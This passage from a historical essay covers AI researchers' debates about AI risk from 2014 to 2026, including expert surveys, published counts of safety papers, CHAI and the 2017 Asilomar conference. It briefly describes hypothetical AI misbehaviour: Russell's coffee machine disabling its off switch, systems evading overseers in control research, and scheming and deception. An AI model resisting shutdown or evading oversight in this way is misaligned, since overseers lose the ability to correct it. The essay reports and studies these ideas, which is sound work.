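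Brooks's predictions about machines with bodies have held up better. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the latest study from AI100, the hundred-year project Horvitz had started at Stanford, still listed embodied AI as an open grand challenge. Brooks also forecast that with spectacular luck AI would have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. That forecast runs until 2044, though it may be hard to say what would count as a test.

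### Intelligence without a will of its own

Etzioni's main objection was that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", a criticism that did not depend on dates. He compared expecting an AI system to pursue purposes of its own to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Michael Littman of Brown University argued along similar lines in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, his response to the headlines about the open letter. He was worried about trading programs and power grids, but not about computers that suddenly wake up and turn on people.

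LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, but he made the argument most fully after 2016. In 2015, according to Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, he mostly remarked that the people who feared a machine would remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that the impulse to dominate comes from a survival instinct, which animals evolved and AI systems have no reason to share. He later told Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, that even among people, the smartest do not want to rule the others. Perrigo replied that the people who do want to rule are the ones who end up in power.

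Pinker had made much the same point about evolution on Edge.org, and Russell and MIRI had already agreed that malice was not the problem. The coffee machine in Russell's example disables its off switch without any survival instinct, so LeCun's argument does not rule out the danger that worried Russell.

Etzioni's point about autonomy is harder to dismiss, because Russell's argument, as Muehlhauser retold it for the World Economic Forum, assumes a machine that makes and carries out its own plans. A calculator does neither, but that is because its makers designed it to be passive. Customers also pay for machines that act without constant instructions, and in 2014 Google was already testing cars that made their own decisions on the road. If passive machines are safe, somebody has to make sure companies build only passive ones, and Etzioni did not explain who would do that or how.

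### The cost of alarm

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, debated Russell, Veloso, Nate Soares of MIRI and the roboticist Ron Arkin on 30 June 2015. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the panellists' estimates of the time until superhuman AI ranged from 5 to 150 years. Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should start at once, but he thought doomsday scenarios could cut off research funding or provoke a backlash that stopped progress. Society would then lose the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

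Soares replied that nobody was asking researchers to stop, as FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported. He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them serve human goals. Arkin called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help, and suggested requiring applicants for National Science Foundation grants to describe the social effects of their work.

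Atkinson had accused some of the panellists of Luddism, and in December ITIF (2015) jokingly nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, alongside campaigners against killer robots and states that had banned red-light cameras. In January ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of a public vote. Atkinson conceded that Musk and Hawking were not really Luddites, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. In June, ITIF's *It's Going to Kill Us! And Other Myths About the Future* (2016) compared AI to shovels and tractors. Its five "myths" included biased algorithms and lost privacy as well as extinction, so ITIF was by then defending AI against nearly all its critics.

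There is little sign that research funding suffered. Companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI by 2016, and the earlier AI winters had followed inflated promises. A regulatory backlash was more plausible. But whether slower progress would be a loss depends on how dangerous AI is, so Atkinson's argument does not answer Russell's. In MIT Technology Review in 2016, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied to a related complaint, that people who warn about AI forget its benefits. They pointed out that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

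### Dietterich and Horvitz's middle position

Dietterich and Horvitz, whose names came second and third on the open letter, after Russell's, thought that a runaway superintelligence was unlikely and that research on safety was urgent. They published a first version of their argument, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, on a computing blog on 26 January 2015. The journal version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, appeared that October and sorted the near-term risks into five classes.

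| Risk | Example | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | A learned system meets a situation its designers did not foresee | A second process that monitors the system and steps in |
| Cyberattacks | An attacker tampers with the training data | Proof that a system can survive large attacks before it makes high-stakes decisions |
| The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 125 mph | Systems that work out what people mean, and ask |
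| Shared control | A pilot takes over from the autopilot without knowing what is happening | Systems that foresee when a person will have to take over |
| Economic effects | Typical wages fall behind output per person | Economic policy to spread the gains |

They doubted the intelligence explosion because nobody had studied it formally and because it conflicted with what computer scientists knew about how quickly problems of learning and reasoning become too hard to compute. Selman made this second argument too. They accepted that a system that redesigned itself might still make significant jumps, and added that a program in charge of weapons, financial markets or machines that make biological molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". This answers Brooks and Etzioni rather well, since it means the danger depends on what people connect a system to.

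They wanted computer scientists to keep studying loss of control even if the risk was very small and far off, and to adopt safety practices if it proved significant. So they disagreed with Russell mainly about how likely the extreme case was and what to do first. They regarded many stories about superintelligence as variations on the example of the car and the airport, and their remedy resembles how the robot behaves in the cooperative game of 2016. They did not discuss whether a system would still accept corrections from users far less capable than itself.

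In January they had also written that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". The next sentence began with "however" and led into a call for more research. A writer on the forum LessWrong quoted the article only as far as the doomsday sentence. After readers, including Jacob Steinhardt, protested, the writer added the missing text and withdrew the headline. The post is now titled *(misleading title removed)*. The October version of the article omits the doomsday sentence and lowers the speed of the car it describes, which was 300 mph in January.

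Newspapers were less willing to correct themselves. In a video for an AAAI prize, Horvitz said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen". He explained that he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they used AI. Prowse (2015), a reader who shared the BBC's story on 28 January, copied its headline as "AI will not kill us, says Microsoft Research chief". The version now online, BBC News' *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, contrasts Horvitz with Hawking and Musk but does not mention that all three had signed the same letter that month.

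The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'* reported that Horvitz had "dismissed fears". HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* presented him as disagreeing with Bill Gates, and mentioned the open letter as one Hawking and Musk had signed. According to Galef's *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* (2015), Horvitz said on the radio programme Science Friday in April that he and Gates had talked at length and agreed that the issues needed attention. He said the supposed split came from over-interpreting a few words. He was still largely optimistic, but he was relying on the kind of work the letter had asked for.

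### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam collected sceptical statements by Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng for Marginal Revolution, an economics blog. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a reply on Slate Star Codex, listed eminent researchers who were worried, but neither list could show which view was more common.

In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual takeover by machines, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite that result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and describe a new poll they ran in 2012 and 2013, which Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*.

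They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to it, and by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it existed. They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years and within thirty years of its arrival. Finally, respondents assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

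| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 more years | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
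| 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that "the experts" put the chance of a bad outcome at 31%. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that the two had organised or hosted, and the more technical groups gave much lower figures. The relevant group for a claim about mainstream AI scientists is the 29 highly cited researchers, who gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%. That average could reflect nearly everyone answering around 8%, or two or three people being almost certain and the rest unconcerned.

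The replies may not have been typical either. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", and others who found the idea absurd could have deleted the email. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the highly cited researchers who had not replied. Two then replied, and both expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their group's average. This is mildly reassuring, but the other 15 still did not reply. The published dates also leave out respondents who ticked "never", as 28 did for the 90% question.

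The poll shows that some of the most cited people in AI already saw a real chance of disaster before the op-ed with Hawking appeared, though it can't establish how worried the profession was. Selman, who also took part, called recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning" in a signed remark on PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni suspected that Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5%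 chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

He published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he combined the last two groups, which together made up 92.5% of respondents. By 2019 the magazine had softened the headline to say that most experts considered AI less of a threat than readers might think.

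Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered him saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They were perhaps 15 of the 100 researchers he contacted, so the result refutes Etzioni's headline but doesn't show what most experts believed.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys' results on timing did not conflict. Most of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years to reach an even chance of human-level AI, and superintelligence would presumably come later. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Bostrom thought the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early. Etzioni had therefore classified Russell and Bostrom, the two best-known advocates of research on AI risk,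 as people who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell said he could as easily have announced that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable, though "expected" would have been fairer than "inevitable".

Their central point was that a danger is not negligible just because it is far off, and that the same is true of climate change. The highly cited researchers' median answers illustrate this if treated as a single forecast: a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. If making it safe takes 25 years of research, work that starts in 2015 will end in 2040. Linear interpolation between the forecast dates gives about a 35% chance that the machines arrive before then. If the work starts in 2040, the chance that they arrive before it ends is 80%. The 25 years is an assumption, and a problem that takes two years to solve could wait, but Muehlhauser expected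 this one to take several decades.

Etzioni's survey is still the better evidence on timing. The Fellows had no special connection with Bostrom, and 41% of them replied. Walsh (2017) names Hinton, Brooks and Norvig among them in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. But Etzioni asked for a date without a probability. Someone who saw a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within forty would naturally have answered "more than 25 years", so the fact that no Fellow chose the next decade does not mean that every Fellow ruled it out.

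In early 2017 Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's timing question to 200 people who had published at AAAI or IJCAI. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061, compared with 2040 in the earlier poll. Readers of a news website gave 2039. Etzioni was therefore right that Müller and Bostrom's full sample expected human-level AI sooner than the profession did. Walsh did not ask about harm, but Katja Grace and colleagues did in a larger series of surveys that began in 2016.

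Etzioni's response of 2 November was brief and friendly. He apologised for quoting an unnamed Fellow in his article who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He was glad everyone agreed on using data and agreed that the media had distorted Bostrom's work. On the rest, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

None of the Fellows chose the ten-year option, and they were right. Those ten years ended in March 2026 without a machine that outdid the best people in practically every field. The 25-year period runs until 2041. In 2020 Etzioni proposed some warning signs that would come before such a machine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, lists them, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success on limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. Language models could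 already solve about 90% of those puzzles when he wrote, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

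## 2016 to 2026: what AI researchers say in surveys

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues asked people who had published at leading conferences what they thought of Russell's argument. Neither Etzioni's survey nor the earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom could show what ordinary AI researchers thought of it. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023, making this the only long-running measure of opinion tied directly to the events of 2014.

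Owain Evans, one of the five researchers who ran the 2016 survey, had attended the San Juan meeting and held an FLI grant. FLI, FHI and Open Philanthropy all supported the survey.

### Russell's argument as a survey question

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. They got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions, so far fewer than 352 people answered any one question.

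Respondents assigned the questions about Russell's argument first read an extract from his Edge.org comment, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces. They then said whether the argument "points at an important problem", and how the problem compared with other problems in AI, both in the value of working on it today and in difficulty.

In 2022 AI Impacts sent the same questions to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, and 738 (17%) replied (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

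| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
| | Very important | 34% | 37% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| How valuable is work on it today? | Much less than on other problems | 22% | 10% |
| | Less | 41% | 30% |
| | The same | 28% | 33% |
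| | More | 7% | 19% |
| | Much more | 1.4% | 8% |
| How hard is it? | Much easier than other problems | 7% | 5% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% |
| | The same | 42% | 29% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% |

In 2016, 70% of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% of them held both views. These views are compatible, because a researcher could accept Russell's reasoning and still think it too early to start. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars was also a complaint about timing. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Slate Star Codex noted that popular accounts often confuse the two questions and treat a distant danger as if it did not exist.

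The respondents were more skeptical of an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues asked them about an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, half of the respondents thought the argument was unlikely or quite unlikely to be right, and only 29% thought it was likely to be. Dietterich and Horvitz had taken much the same position in 2015.

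By 2022, the share of respondents who called Russell's problem at least very important had risen from 39% to 58%, and the share who thought it harder than other problems had risen from 33% to 57%. Respondents were also less sure that it could wait. The share who rated work on it below work on other problems had fallen from 63% to 40%, though only 27% rated it higher.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 replies from authors at six venues and a response rate of 15% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It added AAAI, IJCAI, a journal and a third machine learning conference, ICLR. The problem was very important to 41% of respondents and among the most important in the field to 13%, so the combined share fell from 58% to 54%. Again, 57% thought it harder than other problems, and most did not think it more valuable to work on now.

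The change of venues probably matters little here, because about 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

### More safety research, but not more pessimism

Grace and colleagues separately asked how much priority society should give AI safety research in general, with examples ranging from interpretability and formal verification to long-term existential risk. The share of respondents who wanted it to have more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

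This question had 167, 263 and 1,329 respondents, which gives margins of error of roughly 8, 6 and 2.5 percentage points from random sampling alone. The 19-point rise is far too large to be due to chance, but the two-point difference between 2022 and 2023 could easily be.

The rise is more impressive than it looks because respondents compared the priority they wanted safety research to have with the priority it already had. The share who wanted more grew between 2016 and 2022, even though the field became much bigger. Someone who wanted ten times the 2016 level of research, and got it, would have moved from "more" to "about the same".

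The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused the rise. The figure changed little over the following year, despite the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and a great deal of publicity.

Researchers did not become clearly more pessimistic over the same period, and their expectation of catastrophe grew far less than their support for safety research. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would be "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, with human extinction as the example. The average was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023. However, the median chance of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%.

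In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 what the main misunderstandings were, 74 people described some. Eleven of them mentioned the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and seven mentioned the influence of fiction.

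### An open question about the biggest worry

A team at University College London (UCL) got a very different impression of the profession by asking a different kind of question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) is based on 4,260 usable responses collected in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv since 2020.

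One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three per answer. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% and existential risk for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues called this a corrective to the "AI safety" focus on long-term, speculative risks.

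The UCL question allowed one worry each, so 54% of researchers can call a problem very important even when few name it. If all researchers thought the same ten problems very important, and their biggest worries were spread evenly among the ten, each problem would get 100% when researchers were asked about it directly and 10% when they had to pick one.

This happens in practice with misinformation and inequality. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved.

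| Subject | When asked about it directly (2023) | Named as the biggest worry (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 86% (substantial or extreme concern) | 8.8% |
| Economic inequality | 71% (substantial or extreme concern) | 3.8% |
| Objectives that don't match what people want | 54% (very important, or among the most important) | 4.0% (alignment and control), 3.4% (existential risk) |

The comparison is rough because the scales differ. Still, the figure for misinformation fell by about nine tenths when the question changed, and the figure for inequality fell by more. The last column doesn't show that AI researchers don't care about inequality. The figure for Russell's problem fell by a roughly similar proportion.

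The order of concerns is also fairly similar in the two surveys. In 2023, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals were not set right ranked seventh of eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern. It came behind misinformation, manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control, inequality, dangerous groups with powerful tools, and bias. Most AI researchers seem to regard the danger Russell described as real and worth studying, but to worry more about several others.

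The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" were separate small categories. Adding them to existential risk and alignment gives 12%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in more than one category. Karanam, who had done most of the sorting, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% was not the full story. She thought the language of existential risk had grown from a niche ideology into a more mainstream way of thinking about AI.

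About half of the UCL respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and their worries differed from those of the other respondents. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their biggest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The figures for hype were 2% and 10%.

### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the 2023 survey undermines its findings. They say that Grace's team treated AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of human extinction hides how uncertain and divided the researchers are. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

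The objection to forecasting is strong, and Grace's own results support it. In 2023, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the 69-year gap must come largely from how the questions were worded. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the guesses are probably unreliable but still informative, because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried.

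This criticism applies less to the question about Russell's argument, which doesn't ask for a forecast. However, respondents read only one side of a debate, attributed to a man whose textbook many of them had studied, and some probably agreed out of politeness or deference. This makes the level of agreement in any one year hard to interpret, but it affects the change between years much less. If Russell's name added ten points to the share who thought the problem very important in both 2016 and 2022, that share would still have risen by 19 points without his name.

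Grace's main criticism of the UCL survey is that the people who answered it may not be representative. She puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her own, and says the team reported no effort to reduce or measure the bias this might cause. O'Donovan's team gives 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Grace also complains that the team seems to have discarded 20% of the completed surveys. The 2026 paper explains that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

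AI Impacts did more to address this problem. In 2023 it offered each respondent $50 and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about these effects little or not at all gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

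In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author. This could matter for a question about mainstream AI scientists, since heads of laboratories and scientific societies have more citations than most. But Grace and colleagues found little difference in the answers. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

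Surveys by other teams have found somewhat less concern. In a 2019 survey, machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

### Familiarity and concern

For a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 replies. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth held both views. Forty-two percent thought AI systems better than the best human scientists were too far away to be worth worrying about.

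Many respondents were unfamiliar with the terms used in AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the standard name for Russell's second point, about self-preservation and resources, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. A third were equally unfamiliar with the "AI alignment problem". Some may well have known the ideas without the labels, as anyone who had heard Russell's story about the coffee machine would. But 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", a claim that Russell's story casts doubt on.

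Field found that the least concerned people were also the least familiar with these concepts, and suggested that better explanation should come first. That may be right, but the finding doesn't show that explanation would change anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them reached through a safety fellowship, who were bound to be both well informed and worried. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and a sceptic could give that gap as much weight as Field gives the other.

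### No measurement before 2015

The Grace surveys show that in mid-2016 a majority of publishing researchers already thought Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and that support for work on it then grew considerably. They can't show how much of this was due to Russell and his colleagues, because the first survey went out sixteen months after the open letter and nobody had put these questions to AI researchers before 2015. Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll used different questions and mostly different kinds of respondents. Opinion may have moved sharply between 2014 and 2016, or the 70% who saw a problem of at least moderate importance may have held that view all along.

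The op-ed, the conference, the letter and the first grants can have had only a limited effect by 2016, because nearly two thirds of survey respondents that year still thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

The growth after 2016 has several possible causes. AI systems became far more capable, safety research produced more results for people to judge, and many new researchers entered the field. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, and so had started around 2018, two years after CHAI was founded. Much of the change may therefore come from newcomers rather than from older researchers who changed their minds. In 2022 AI Impacts also wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey to compare the same people's answers over time, which could help distinguish between these two explanations.

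All these answers also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but those answers are now about two years old. In 2016 respondents expected it to take about 43 years to reach a 50% chance that AI could routinely produce theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but AI systems are already proving major open conjectures. The opinion that work on Russell's problem can wait is the most likely to have changed, because it depended most on human-level AI being far away.

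## 2017 to 2026: the subject's standing in universities and what explains it

Papers, academic posts and teaching are a harder test of academic legitimacy than survey answers, because a researcher can say in a survey within a minute that AI safety deserves more research, but writing a paper about it can take a year. In early 2014 the subject had fewer than five full-time researchers by MIRI's count, no centre in a computer science department and a few pages in the standard textbook.

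### Papers at the main conferences

The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. It classed nine papers from 2019 as AI safety, or 0.3% of that year's total, and 999 from 2026, or 8.3%. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet met. The share rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT came out.

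These papers deal only partly with what worried Russell. Of the 2,328 safety papers from all years, 28% concern interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network), 25% concern attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, and 20% concern training methods for alignment. A company that thought superintelligence impossible would still want most of this research. Only 34 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, which means getting safe work out of a system that may be trying to evade its overseers.

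The count is also approximate, because the boundary between safety and related subjects such as reliability is unclear. It excludes preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. But 25-fold growth is too great for unclear boundaries to explain.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, made a broader count that included almost any AI research related to safety or security. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, and that annual output roughly quadrupled over the period. These articles still made up only about 2% of AI research, since the rest of the field was growing too. They averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so other researchers were evidently reading them.

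### CHAI, its graduates and the textbook

In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI with a five-year grant that now stands at $11,955,246, part of it for training students. This is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual average of CHAI's first grant, made in 2016. The centre had become more secure, but it still depended heavily on the donor that had helped to start it.

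Some researchers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) became professors, and others went to work outside universities. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on the off-switch game as a doctoral student, now teaches at MIT and supervises his own students. Rohin Shah went to DeepMind, and Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's first professors, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024.

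Even a famous group with generous donors could lose its place at a university. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. FHI had existed for 19 years, and its Nick Bostrom had received by far the most money of any winner of the 2015 grants.

The standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, changed more in its fourth edition (2020) than the space it gives to risk suggests. In the preface, Russell and Norvig explain that earlier editions assumed that the designer supplies the objective. They no longer assume that a system knows its objective. The chapter on simple decisions now includes the argument for deferring to a human, and the chapter on decisions with several agents includes the paperclip game. In the 1995 edition, the discussion of risk came at the very end of the book.

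Russell wrote the book, so the new edition is not independent evidence of what the profession thought. Lecturers can still skip these pages, and many students now learn machine learning from other books. But a doctoral student can now find the problem in the ordinary syllabus.

### From universities to companies

Academics were still slow to respect the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. She also called the subject "super, super hot" and said that universities had no shortage of students for it.

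By then companies led much of the work. Training one of the largest models in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, more than any computer science department could afford. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models. From about 2022 the companies became stricter about what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which comments from outside the research team were mostly about appearances, and said it affected which projects people were willing to start.

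Universities do far more safety research in absolute terms than they did in 2014, and they produce most of the papers. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers articles from 2019 to 2024, ranks Carnegie Mellon first with 646 articles and Tsinghua University second with 588. Eight of the ten largest producers are universities or academies. Companies, however, produce many of the most influential papers. Google published only 363 articles, but these averaged about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's.

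The scientists of 2015 wanted universities to study AI risk before companies built very capable systems. Universities took up the subject, but most of the growth in papers came after companies had pulled ahead of them, and a professor now often needs a company's permission to examine the most important systems.

### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI's second conference shows how much easier the subject had become to discuss in two years. FLI held it at Asilomar in California, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009 and recommended reassuring the public. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names more than 150 attendees, about twice as many as had gone to San Juan. LeCun, Ng and Etzioni all took part in panels. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who later ran AI companies of their own, also attended.

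Speakers at San Juan had mostly discussed what researchers might do, but at Asilomar the grant winners spent two days presenting the research they had done. Christiano, a doctoral student at the time of the first meeting, now spoke as a grant winner from OpenAI. Soares of MIRI sat on the technical panel with Amodei, Legg and Stefano Ermon of Stanford. According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the panel also included an exchange between Soares and LeCun.

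One participant described respected researchers calling for "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research, and the audience applauding. A taboo of this kind can end quickly. Suppose ten researchers in a department privately think the subject is worth studying, but the first will say so only after hearing it from one other person, the second only after hearing it from two, and so on up to the tenth. All ten will stay silent until someone else, such as a respected visitor, speaks up. They will then follow one after another, although none of them has changed their mind.

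This is probably part of what happened between 2014 and 2017, since Selman recalled that many researchers had privately changed their views earlier. It also means the applause is weak evidence of what people believed. The same participant thought the conference had made everyone aware of a general agreement, whether or not it was real.

The conference produced 23 principles, and the Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatures on them. One principle calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", words that do not appear in the 2015 letter. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that various groups later produced over a dozen other sets of AI principles.

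### How the signatories divided

The people who signed the 2015 letter could agree on it because it had so little content, and from 2023 they disagreed openly. Hinton left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers. Fortune reports that he distinguishes people's misuse of AI, which is already happening, from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor. In March 2023 Bengio and Russell signed an FLI letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Fortune (2023) reported that by July two of the three "godfathers of A.I." saw the technology as a potential cause of humanity's downfall.

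The third, LeCun, told the BBC that June that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous". He had held much the same opinion when he signed in 2015, while Hinton and Bengio had changed their views.

Several other signatories were building AI. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Suleyman leads AI at Microsoft, Musk founded xAI, and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence. Nothing in the letter discouraged signatories from building AI, though critics sometimes call it hypocrisy. The signatories had asked for research on making AI beneficial, and each of these men could say that his company did some.

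In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories, and Russell, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei also signed. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it was meant to show how many experts shared this concern. Some taboo evidently remained eight years after the open letter.

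*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that a speech to the European Parliament soon echoed the sentence, and that the European Commission later appointed Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

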